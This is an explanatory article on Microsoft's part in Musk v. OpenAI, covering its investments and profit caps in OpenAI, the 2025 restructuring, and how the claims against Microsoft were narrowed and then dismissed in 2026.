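# Microsoft as a Defendant in Musk v. OpenAI

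## The donations, the investments and the parties

*Musk v. Altman*, better known as *Musk v. OpenAI*, is a lawsuit in the federal court for the Northern District of California about the change of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from a charity into a large commercial business. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, filed it in August 2024 against OpenAI's corporate entities, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman (together, the OpenAI defendants). In November 2024 he added Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft went to trial on a claim of aiding and abetting. Musk alleged that the OpenAI defendants had breached a charitable trust, a legal duty to use his donations for the specific purpose he gave them for, and that Microsoft had knowingly helped. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim on 18 May 2026, after an advisory jury, whose verdict did not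 bind her, found that Musk had sued too late.

The two sides largely agree on who paid what to OpenAI, and when. Gonzalez Rogers set out the history in a summary judgment ruling on 15 January 2026, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Summary judgment decides claims before trial when there is no real dispute of fact. A judge considering it must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing it, here Musk. This rule affects the inferences in the ruling, but hardly affects the dates and dollar amounts, which the judge treated as undisputed.

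### A nonprofit and its largest donor

Musk, Altman, Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI, Inc. as a nonprofit in December 2015. Google had recently bought DeepMind, the London laboratory that the founders thought most likely to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), they wanted a rival that would keep Google from monopolising the technology. OpenAI's founding papers gave its purpose as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The technology was to benefit the public, OpenAI would "seek to open source" it, and nobody was to run the organisation for private gain. Musk and Altman became co-chairs.

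The founding donors pledged $1 billion, but Kahn found from tax records that the nonprofit received only a fraction of it. Musk gave about $38 million, which he said was about 60% of OpenAI's early funding, according to Legal Reader. Estimates of his total at trial ran as high as $44 million. Of the $38 million, $12.7 million was rent on OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020, and most of the rest came in gifts of $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017.

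All of Musk's $38 million reached OpenAI through intermediaries. At first he gave to YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI while it waited for its own tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund permanently gives up ownership of the money, takes the tax deduction immediately, and then recommends which charities should receive it. The OpenAI defendants argued that donating this way had ended Musk's legal connection to the donations.

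In 2017 the founders came to think that AGI would need far more capital than donations could supply. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever leaned towards a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". In September Musk told the others by email that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying with the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about that structure. OpenAI gave a different account in a blog post that GeekWire summarised, saying that Musk had agreed a for-profit structure was necessary and that the talks failed only when the others refused him full control.

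Musk resigned from OpenAI's board on 20 February 2018, promising to "continue to donate and advise". He kept paying OpenAI's rent, contributing just under $10 million more, and made his last payment on 14 September 2020.

### The capped-profit company

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership under the nonprofit that could take investors' money and give employees something like shares. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Each investor agreed in advance to a cap on their returns, and any profit above it belonged to the nonprofit. In the first round the cap was 100 times the investment, so a backer who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds.

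The nonprofit's board kept control of the partnership. Investors signed documents topped with a purple warning box, accepting that OpenAI's mission came before their returns. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on decisions where the mission and those returns might conflict.

On paper, the charity controlled the for-profit side and would receive a share of whatever remained after investors and staff had received their capped returns. The judge added that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property and all the employees to the for-profit side, and that the combined cap was "north of $250 billion". OpenAI had left both facts out of its announcement.

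### Microsoft's investments

Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft took no part in that first round. The early backers included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of the investor Reid Hoffman. But OpenAI was already a Microsoft customer. In 2016, with Musk's approval, Microsoft had supplied it with discounted computing in exchange for being named as a sponsor. According to emails in the court file reviewed by GeekWire, Altman told Musk in August 2016 that he had negotiated a "$50 million compute donation" over three years and asked whether Musk objected to leaving Amazon. Musk said he slightly preferred Microsoft.

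Altman called Microsoft's discount a donation. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026 that the motive had been commercial from the beginning and that Microsoft expected promotional advantages in return, according to Quartz. Microsoft's conduct in 2017 fits his testimony. Musk personally pitched Nadella a far larger job, 10,000 servers to train an AI to play the video game Dota 2, and Microsoft's cloud managers turned it down as too expensive.

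Altman came back in March 2018 with plans for a commercial venture, which drew a sceptical email from Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott. A year later Scott had become an advocate, alarmed at how far ahead Google was in training large models. Microsoft signed its first investment in July 2019. The terms of this deal and the later ones, taken from the ruling on FindLaw except for the last row, were these:

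| Date | What Microsoft put in | What it received | Cap as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Discounted computing | Credit as a sponsor | – |
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Rights to profits up to $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | Rights to redeem up to $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | Rights to redeem up to $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |
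| Late 2024 | $750 million | A further interest in the for-profit subsidiary | – |
| October 2025 | Its earlier investments, converted | About 27% of the successor company, without a cap | – |

Microsoft's first $1 billion gave it voting rights as well as a share of profits. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 lists "Major Decisions" that needed the consent of the limited partners, including any change of structure, merger or dissolution. Votes were proportional to contributions, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. Microsoft never had a board seat, but GeekWire pointed out that it had an effective veto over these decisions.

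The public did not learn of the 2021 round until January 2023. By then ChatGPT had been out for two months, and Microsoft was putting $10 billion into OpenAI Global, LLC, the entity that replaced OpenAI LP. In an April 2022 email that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the jury, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to end up as IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on the young Microsoft for the software of its first personal computers, and Microsoft later outgrew IBM.

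### What the caps allowed

The three caps, of $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion, total $92 billion. The same figure appears in a memo that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent to its board in January 2023, and that Molo questioned Nadella about on 11 May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) described it as the return Microsoft was aiming for on about $13 billion. California Insider reported that the memo called it the "target redemption amount". None of the press accounts of the memo shows how Smith reached the number, so it is an inference that he added the caps. The inference is fairly safe, because the total matches to the billion and the judge also described the later caps as limits on what Microsoft could "redeem".

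It is less clear whether the $92 billion included the return of Microsoft's own money. Kahn, working from deal documents in January 2023, reported that once OpenAI's first investors had their capital back, Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, then 49% until it had made a profit of $92 billion. Its share would then pass to the nonprofit. The Decoder (2023) likewise counted the $13 billion separately, for a total of $105 billion. The caps in the ruling, however, read more naturally as limits on everything Microsoft could take out.

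By Kahn's account, OpenAI would have had to earn about $17 billion for Microsoft to get its money back, and about another $188 billion before the cap stopped the payments. Nadella told the court that the return could as easily have been zero, and OpenAI's finances gave that some support, since in 2022 it expected to lose $544.5 million. But a cap that high does little for the charity, which was to receive the profits above it. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, recognized this before the first deal. She wrote to Nadella in July 2019 that the cap exceeded the value of 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She also expected the main return to come from sales of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which were not capped. A Microsoft executive testified that the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship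 by the time of the trial.

OpenAI negotiated these profit caps deal by deal. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum note, reports that Altman put the multiple in "single digits" in 2021, which is consistent with the sixfold caps of 2021 and 2023. Those caps were much tighter than the first round's hundredfold cap, but the growth clause loosened the caps.

Compounded at 20% a year, the $60 billion cap would have risen to $72 billion in January 2025, $86.4 billion in 2026, $103.7 billion in 2027 and $124.4 billion in 2028, when the increase would have been $20.7 billion. After ten increases, in January 2034, the cap would have passed $371 billion. In any year when Microsoft drew less than the increase, the amount it could still receive would have grown, and the nonprofit would have had to wait longer to be paid.

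Molo told the court that the increases would have more than doubled the $92 billion in less than four years. That is true if the 20% applied to the whole sum. The judge applied the 20% only to the $60 billion from 2023. On her reading, the total would have reached about $156 billion in January 2028 and would not have doubled until January 2030. Only the first increase took effect, because the October 2025 restructuring removed the caps, as GeekWire noted in its report on Nadella's testimony.

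### The joint development agreement

Alongside its 2019 investment, Microsoft signed a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement with both OpenAI LP and OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that had received Musk's donations. Microsoft agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and became the exclusive cloud supplier to both entities. It also obtained a one-year exclusive licence to commercialise one of their models, which OpenAI could not make open source during that year.

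Brockman had described a looser arrangement in public, telling Fortune in 2019 that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology and would refuse if a licence ran against the mission. The required year of closure is the term of the agreement hardest to reconcile with the founding papers, although those had promised only to "seek" to open source the technology. In September 2020, the month of Musk's last payment, the press reported that Microsoft held an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Amendments in 2021 and 2023 added more supercomputing and widened Microsoft's rights in what OpenAI developed.

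In the 2019 and 2021 agreements, both OpenAI entities also assured Microsoft that they had the legal power to sign and that signing would not breach any obligation to a third party. The 2023 amendment contained a similar promise about carrying out the agreement. Commercial contracts routinely include such clauses, which give the buyer a claim against the seller if the statement is false. The clauses are good evidence of what OpenAI told Microsoft, but they cannot show that OpenAI owed its donors nothing or that Microsoft had learned nothing from other sources. Musk's case required both that OpenAI had an obligation to its donors and that Microsoft knew about it.

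### The October 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end its capped-profit structure by turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pay unlimited returns but whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. Microsoft had held a veto since 2019, so the conversion needed its approval, and a large financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the conversion. The two companies also had to agree how large a stake Microsoft would receive in exchange for its capped rights. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. They settled on 32.5% for Microsoft, which new investors' money diluted to about 27% by the closing on 28 October 2025.

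OpenAI (2025) valued that stake at roughly $135 billion. This was nearly ten times the $13.75 billion Microsoft had invested and already more than the old $92 billion target, although it was a paper valuation, whereas the caps had limited cash. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran to 2032, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business. Fortune (2025) described this as the end of Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights, which is slightly overstated because OpenAI's programming interface, through which other companies build on its models, stayed exclusive to Azure until the two companies loosened the arrangement again in April 2026.

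The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, slightly less than Microsoft. Fortune described the company as still under the foundation's control, while GeekWire called the foundation a minority shareholder in a company it had once controlled. A minority owner can control a company if it has the power to choose the board, but the foundation no longer has first claim on all returns above a cap.

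## How Microsoft was added to the suit and which claims fell before trial

Musk sued OpenAI twice before he sued Microsoft. He filed the first suit on 29 February 2024 in California state court in San Francisco. Microsoft was not a defendant, but Musk's lawyers described OpenAI as a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, a phrase quoted in Silicon Republic's *Musk names Microsoft as a defendant in amended OpenAI lawsuit*. Musk withdrew the suit without a public explanation, in June according to Entrepreneur and in July according to Silicon Republic. He sued again in federal court on 5 August 2024, still without naming Microsoft as a defendant.

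### The complaint of November 2024

Microsoft became a defendant on 14 November 2024, when Musk's lawyers Toberoff and Parkkinen filed the 107-page *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), which contained 26 claims. "Verified" means that Musk swore to its contents under penalty of perjury.

Two plaintiffs joined Musk. One was Shivon Zilis, an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, and a former member of OpenAI's board. The other was xAI, the AI company he had started in March 2023. The new defendants included Reid Hoffman, who had sat on the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft at the same time, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice president who had held a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board. Musk also listed Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, without accusing him of anything. One claim required the attorney general to be a party, and Bonta had not agreed to join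 as a plaintiff.

Toberoff and Parkkinen gave three reasons for amending the complaint. First, they had only expected OpenAI's full conversion into a for-profit business in August, but they wrote that OpenAI and Microsoft had since hired investment banks to negotiate Microsoft's stake and set a two-year deadline for finishing the conversion. Second, they alleged that the two companies were making investors promise not to fund competitors such as xAI. Third, they alleged that OpenAI's safety practices had become much worse.

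The bank negotiations and the alleged promises both involve Microsoft and explain why Musk acted in November. They explain less well why he had not sued Microsoft earlier, given that he had been calling OpenAI its subsidiary since February. The antitrust claims are probably part of the reason. Reuters' *Musk expands lawsuit against OpenAI, adding Microsoft and antitrust claims* (2024) reported the new defendant and the new claims together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so a plaintiff has to identify at least two parties to an agreement. He also has to show that he was injured as a competitor or customer, which Musk could not easily do as a donor. With Microsoft as a defendant and xAI as a plaintiff, the complaint had an alleged partner for OpenAI and an alleged victim. This explanation is an inference from the claims,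 but it fits the dates.

Throughout the complaint, Musk's lawyers accused Microsoft of taking over a charity in all but name. "Microsoft is now OpenAI, and OpenAI, Microsoft," they wrote. They alleged that Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's main funder and only supplier of computing power to make OpenAI break its promises to Musk, and that it had obtained exclusive licences to technology OpenAI was supposed to share. They also alleged that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft helped to bring him back within four days and then to choose a friendlier board. According to the complaint, the two companies together held nearly 70% of the generative AI market and defended that share partly by selling below cost.

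The lawyers alleged much of this "on information and belief", the standard phrase for claims a plaintiff believes but cannot yet show first-hand. For instance, they argued that Microsoft must have known the terms of Musk's gifts because no investor would put in $13.75 billion without reading the recipient's founding documents.

### Sixteen claims against Microsoft

Sixteen of the 26 claims named Microsoft. The table groups them by type.

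| Type | Number | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with Musk's contract | 1 | Dismissed 15 January 2026 |
| Unjust enrichment | 1 | Dismissed as a separate claim 15 January 2026, but still available as a remedy |
| Aiding and abetting | 3 | One went to trial; the other two had left the case by January 2026 |
| Antitrust and unfair competition | 9 | One dismissed 4 March 2025; eight postponed to a second phase |
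| Racketeering | 2 | Dismissed for good in August 2025 |

The three aiding-and-abetting claims alleged that Microsoft had helped others commit different wrongs. One was fraud on Musk. Another was a breach of fiduciary duty to Musk, meaning a legal duty to act in his interest. In the third claim, Musk and Zilis sued on behalf of the nonprofit, alleging that Altman and Brockman had breached their duties as its directors with Microsoft's help. Only the claim about duties to Musk reached a jury.

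Musk's claims against Microsoft all depended on what it had done with or through OpenAI, because Microsoft had made him no promises. He did not accuse Microsoft itself of breaching a charitable trust.

### The injunction Musk did not get

Later in November 2024, Musk and his co-plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains a defendant until the trial is over. They wanted Gonzalez Rogers to forbid agreements not to invest in OpenAI's rivals, overlaps between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft, any step towards converting the nonprofit, and business between OpenAI and companies in which the defendants had a financial interest.

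Gonzalez Rogers criticized the request at the hearing on 4 February 2025. She told Musk's side that their wording "would effectively have me running the business", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit*. She also asked why anyone would give $45 million without a written contract. Toberoff answered that Musk had been close to Altman and that there were emails and text messages. Fortune (2025) reported that she had a high bar for granting this kind of order.

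She refused all four requests on 4 March 2025 in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). To get an injunction, plaintiffs must normally show that they will probably win, that they will suffer harm no later award could repair, that the balance of hardship favours them and that the order would serve the public. Courts in California let a stronger showing on one point make up for a weaker one on another, but plaintiffs must at least raise serious questions about who is right.

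#### The alleged pressure on investors

The request that mattered most to Microsoft concerned what the plaintiffs called a "fund no competitors" edict. They said that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors during OpenAI's October 2024 funding round not to fund competitors. Gonzalez Rogers first removed Musk from this part of the case because he and xAI were separate parties and he had shown no competitive injury of his own. xAI remained and argued that the edict was a group boycott.

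Courts treat a true group boycott as illegal without studying its effect on the market. In the classic form, competitors agree to cut a rival off from something it needs. In the other form that xAI alleged, a dominant firm presses businesses at another level, here the investors, to cut off the rival. The plaintiff then has to prove that those businesses also agreed with one another.

As evidence of the edict, xAI submitted articles from the Financial Times, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal. The judge called newspaper articles "classic hearsay", meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof that they are true. The defendants cannot cross-examine a reporter's unnamed source, so the articles would not count as proof at trial. A judge may consider them at the injunction stage, but Gonzalez Rogers gave them little weight, partly because xAI admitted that it could not produce a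 sworn statement from even one investor. The articles were weaker still against Microsoft, which they mentioned only in passing as one of OpenAI's investors. They described no agreement between the two companies, and she would not infer one from their close business relationship.

xAI tried to repair the gap with statements attached to its final brief. Its finance chief swore that an investor in OpenAI had declined to put money into xAI because of the edict. The judge disregarded the statements because they came too late for the defendants to answer, and she added that they would not have changed the result. The finance chief was repeating what an investor had told him, which is hearsay again.

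Altman swore that OpenAI had set no such condition on investing. He said it had warned some investors, who were to receive its confidential information on a continuing basis, that they would lose this access if they took an active stake in a competitor. They could still invest in both OpenAI and xAI, as long as they did not help run xAI while seeing OpenAI's confidential information. The judge thought there might be good business reasons for such a rule and did not decide which version was true. She also thought any harm could wait for a trial, since xAI had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors.

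The ruling helped Microsoft only a little. Gonzalez Rogers had found very little evidence to support an emergency order, but she had not ruled out that the agreement existed, and the boycott claim stayed in the case.

#### Shared directors

Her ruling on the boards did end a claim under Section 8 of the Clayton Act, another antitrust law, which forbids a person to be a director or officer of two competing companies. Hoffman had been on Microsoft's board since 2017 and on OpenAI's from March 2018 to March 2023. Templeton had held the observer's seat from November 2023 to July 2024.

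Both had left OpenAI's board before Musk sued over the overlap. The plaintiffs relied on a rule that a defendant cannot escape a lawsuit just by stopping the conduct, because he could resume it once the case is gone. Gonzalez Rogers held that the rule applies only if the case was sound when filed. The last overlap had ended four months before the amended complaint, so there was no continuing injury to sue over. News reports that Hoffman regretted leaving OpenAI's board did not convince her that he was about to return. She dismissed the claim along with the request.

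#### The conversion

Musk came closer with his request to stop the conversion, which was aimed at OpenAI, not Microsoft. He had no gift agreement setting out conditions, only emails in which the founders discussed a nonprofit and, in 2017, reassured him about it. The judge found the emails suggestive but called his chance of winning "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

But if a charitable trust did exist, the judge thought the other parts of the test would favour Musk. She agreed that using tax-subsidised donations to build a for-profit company would do serious and irreparable harm. In her view, he had weakened his case for urgency by leading a $97.375 billion offer for OpenAI's assets on 10 February, six days after the hearing. She refused the order but proposed to try the trust question early.

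The remaining request, over self-dealing, failed because the relevant law let only certain people sue, including current members of the nonprofit, and Musk and Zilis were both former members.

### Two phases

Gonzalez Rogers estimated that the whole case would not be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028. OpenAI's conversion could be finished long before then, so she offered to hear the central claim in the autumn of 2025 if the parties set the other claims aside.

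On 4 April 2025 she divided the case into two phases and, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Altman Fight Over OpenAI Overhaul Set for March Trial* (2025) reported, set the trial for 16 March 2026. Phase one was to cover whether OpenAI and its leaders had broken promises or duties to Musk concerning the nonprofit mission, and whether Microsoft had wrongly taken part. Phase two was to cover the antitrust, unfair-competition and false-advertising claims. She stayed the antitrust claims indefinitely, suspending work on them without dismissing them. All the claims by Musk's company xAI went into phase two, so xAI had no part in the first trial.

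At this point, it was uncertain whether Microsoft would take part in the trial. Atkins (2025), in *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*, reported that the company had asked to take part even if the judge dismissed the claims against it, and that the judge called this "not logical". The request makes more sense given the complaint, in which Musk asked the court to cancel every contract with a defendant that conflicted with the charity's purposes. Even if Musk won only against OpenAI, Microsoft's licences might have been at risk, so the company would have had good reason to want a lawyer at the trial.

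The April 2025 division of the case is easy to confuse with a later split of the first trial. Berg (2026), in *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*, reported that on 16 April 2026 Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft accepted the judge's proposal for the advisory jury to hear evidence on whether the defendants were liable, with remedies to follow separately. Fortune (2026) was referring to this split when it wrote a few days later that the trial would have two phases, both of which were part of phase one of the case.

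### The motions to dismiss

The defendants had meanwhile filed motions to dismiss, asking the judge to throw out claims without a trial. On such a motion, the judge considers only the complaint, assumes that its factual allegations are true, and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. She ruled on most of the motions on 1 May 2025.

The judge dismissed many of Musk's claims, though Daily Journal's *Judge allows key fraud claim in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft* noted that she let him rewrite some of them. She kept the fraud claims. Courthouse News Service quoted her finding that Musk "adequately alleges" that a promise to preserve the nonprofit was made to obtain his contributions. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Dodge Musk's Fraud Claims in Restructuring Suit* (2025), she also kept the unjust-enrichment claim against both OpenAI and Microsoft, and dismissed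 claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty against OpenAI.

Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, considered the directors' alleged breach of their fiduciary duties to the nonprofit together with the claim that Microsoft had aided it. Once the court removed the breach claim from the case, Microsoft could not be liable for aiding the breach, and by January 2026 neither claim remained. The claim of aiding fraud was also gone by then. Musk had probably removed it by 22 May 2025, when he filed his second amended complaint. In that complaint, the antitrust claims come directly after the fraud claim, where the claim of aiding and abetting fraud had been before.

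The two racketeering claims lasted until August. Musk had brought them under a federal law aimed at criminal enterprises, which offers private plaintiffs triple damages, and alleged that the emails to him were a long series of wire frauds. Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims with prejudice, so Musk could not file them again. In the same order, she let OpenAI proceed with its counterclaims against Musk, which went into phase two. OpenAI said he had made the $97 billion offer as a sham to disrupt its fundraising.

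When Microsoft asked for summary judgment, it faced three phase-one claims: contract interference, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty to Musk.

### The two claims Microsoft defeated

The judge's ruling of 15 January 2026 disposed of two of the three claims against Microsoft. Bloomberg Government's headline, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, was correct about the trial but did not mention this.

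The contract interference claim was the simpler one. A plaintiff has to prove that he had a valid contract with someone, that the defendant knew about it and deliberately acted to disrupt it, and that he suffered a loss as a result. Musk had no signed contract with OpenAI and had relied on an implied one, which a court infers from how people behave. But in October 2025, when the judge ordered him to narrow his case, he chose to pursue unjust enrichment against the OpenAI defendants instead of breach of the implied contract. Microsoft pointed out in a footnote to its brief that there was now no contract for it to have interfered with. Musk's side conceded the point at the hearing on 7 January, which ended the claim.

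Gonzalez Rogers rejected the unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft. Federal courts in California treat unjust enrichment as a quasi-contract claim, in which the court acts as though the parties had an agreement because one of them holds a benefit that in fairness belongs to the other. The plaintiff must therefore have given the defendant something. According to FindLaw's text of the ruling, Gonzalez Rogers found neither evidence nor an allegation that Microsoft had obtained any benefit directly from Musk. His donations had gone to the nonprofit, and Microsoft had paid billions of dollars of its own for its rights. The same claim against OpenAI could proceed because OpenAI had received Musk's money.

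Musk's lawyers also admitted at the hearing that this claim relied on the same evidence and sought the same relief as aiding and abetting. The judge therefore did what courts usually do in that situation and dismissed unjust enrichment as a claim but kept it as a remedy. If Musk proved that Microsoft had aided a breach, he could still ask for the profits it had made from doing so. *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, singled out this qualification.

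The ruling still helped Microsoft. Musk had argued that unjust enrichment required only that Microsoft *should* have known of the wrongdoing, whereas aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge. The judge did not need to decide whether he was right. Once unjust enrichment was only a remedy, Musk could reach Microsoft's gains in phase one only by proving actual knowledge. His choice in October also left him with neither claim against Microsoft, since he had given up the interference claim and the one he chose instead then failed.

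Gonzalez Rogers let the aiding-and-abetting claim go to trial, finding that the evidence of what Microsoft knew was in genuine dispute.

### From five claims to three

Five phase-one claims remained after the January ruling. Four were against the OpenAI defendants: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. The fifth was the aiding-and-abetting claim against Microsoft.

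Musk alleged fraud, saying that Altman and Brockman had promised him in 2017 and 2018 to keep OpenAI a nonprofit while planning the opposite. In January the judge thought a jury could believe this, partly because of private notes in which Brockman worried that such a commitment would turn out to be "a lie". Constructive fraud did not require intent to deceive. It applies when someone gains an advantage by misleading a person to whom they owe a duty of trust.

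The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) confirmed that jury selection would begin on 27 April, six weeks later than first planned. Neither fraud claim went to trial. Musk probably dropped them himself, since the judge had ruled only three months earlier that both could be tried. By 25 April, Fortune was describing his case against OpenAI as two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which made three with the claim against Microsoft.

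In January the judge still called the claim against Microsoft aiding and abetting breach of *fiduciary duty*, but at trial it was called aiding and abetting breach of *charitable trust*. Probably only the label changed. A trustee is one kind of fiduciary, and Musk had always said that OpenAI's duty to him came from his donations and the conditions attached to them. The judge had likewise described the duty behind the constructive-fraud claim as arising under the charitable trust. Once that claim was gone too, breach of charitable trust was the only breach of duty left in phase one, and so the only one Microsoft could have aided.

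## Whether Microsoft's money helped a breach of trust

Microsoft could be liable for aiding and abetting a breach of trust only if OpenAI had committed one, so Musk first had to prove that OpenAI held his donations in a charitable trust and breached it. He then had to prove that Microsoft knew of the breach and substantially assisted it. The jury decided none of these points because it found that Musk had sued too late.

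Musk's claim against Microsoft depended on OpenAI's wrong, which also helped him. Before trial, Microsoft asked the judge to exclude part of the evidence of Musk's damages expert, who had not separated the effects of Microsoft's misconduct from those of OpenAI's. Gonzalez Rogers refused in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She reasoned that an aider is liable for harm its help contributed to, even if others committed the wrong, so Musk did not have to show that Microsoft itself had taken anything from the charity.

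### A specific gift or a general one

A charitable trust in California needs a donor who shows an intention to create it, property to put in it and a charitable purpose. The OpenAI defendants accepted that Musk's gifts were charitable but denied that he had made them for a specific purpose. A charity can spend an unrestricted gift on anything within its mission, but must spend a gift made for a stated use on that use. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* reported the example Gonzalez Rogers gave the jurors: "a gift to a hospital to support medical research on a particular disease" creates a trust, but a general gift to the hospital does not.

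Her example in January had been more favorable to Musk. In the summary judgment ruling published by FindLaw, she wrote that a gift to a hospital or university for medical research could create a trust, even though such places already do research. A donor did not have to add conditions that went beyond the charity's mission. Musk needed that point because the purpose he named was almost identical to OpenAI's own. But a hospital does many things besides studying one disease, so a donor who names the disease rules out most of the ways the hospital could spend the money. In 2016 OpenAI did little except AI research. Requiring it to develop AI safely and openly for the public would have ruled out almost nothing it was then doing, so a juror could reasonably have seen Musk's money as general support.

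Musk's best documents date from OpenAI's founding. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) described 2015 texts in which Altman asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they had to discuss governance first, because he would not pay for a project that later took "the wrong direction". Within weeks, Altman told him of plans for a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. Molo's closing argument on 14 May, covered in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 12*, also relied on OpenAI's state charter and the mission statement on its website. Molo added that Musk had set up all his other companies as for-profits and could easily have done the same with OpenAI.

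The charter and the website are weaker evidence than the texts. Every donor could read them, and they describe OpenAI's purpose but not the terms of any one donor's gift.

Sarah Eddy, who gave part of OpenAI's closing argument, said no other witness and no document supported Musk's account of the conditions. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), she mocked the idea that old donations carried "strings" strong enough to last forever. She also used the founders' 2017 talks against him and pointed to exhibits in which he had not objected to raising as much as $10 billion. Eddy said he had made up the claim that any for-profit arm had to remain a "small adjunct" to the charity.

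Sutskever's testimony helped her. He said he knew of no promise to Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. He had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so he was not simply his ally, but he also held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion.

The defendants had argued that Musk could not sue even if a trust existed, because until 1964 only the state's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, and because Musk had given through intermediaries. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both objections in January. She followed the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, which lets the donor who created a trust enforce it. She ruled that giving through a donor-advised fund made no difference, because Musk had recommended the gifts and the funds had passed them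 on.

In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), one of the precedents she used, a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The terms required the university to support basic research, and the money was to go to another medical school if it failed to comply. The university accepted the money but did not appoint a qualified professor, and the court allowed the donor to sue. Musk had no comparable terms. His texts show that he cared about OpenAI's direction and that Altman knew it, but not what was to happen to the money if the direction changed.

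### What Musk said broke the trust

Musk argued that the breach came with the $10 billion deal of January 2023. OpenAI gave Microsoft more rights to its technology and a larger share of its profits, while its insiders grew rich. Brockman, who had promised the nonprofit $100,000 and never paid it, held shares in the for-profit company worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial. Altman had stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies that did business with OpenAI, including the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion Energy. Molo compared all this to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

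Altman denied stealing a charity. He testified that it was "difficult to even wrap my head around that framing", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), and argued that only a for-profit structure could have raised the money. His lawyers repeatedly cited the nonprofit's stake of about $200 billion in the company.

In his deposition, Musk named two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. The first is hard to enforce because OpenAI's founding papers committed it only to "seek" to open source the technology. The second has better support in the messages, but the nonprofit still exists. Bret Taylor, who chairs it, testified that its board controls both the foundation and the company even though the foundation owns only 26% of the company, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends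 partnership with OpenAI*. The foundation can therefore control the company, but seven of its eight directors also sit on the company's board, which leaves only one who looks after the charity alone.

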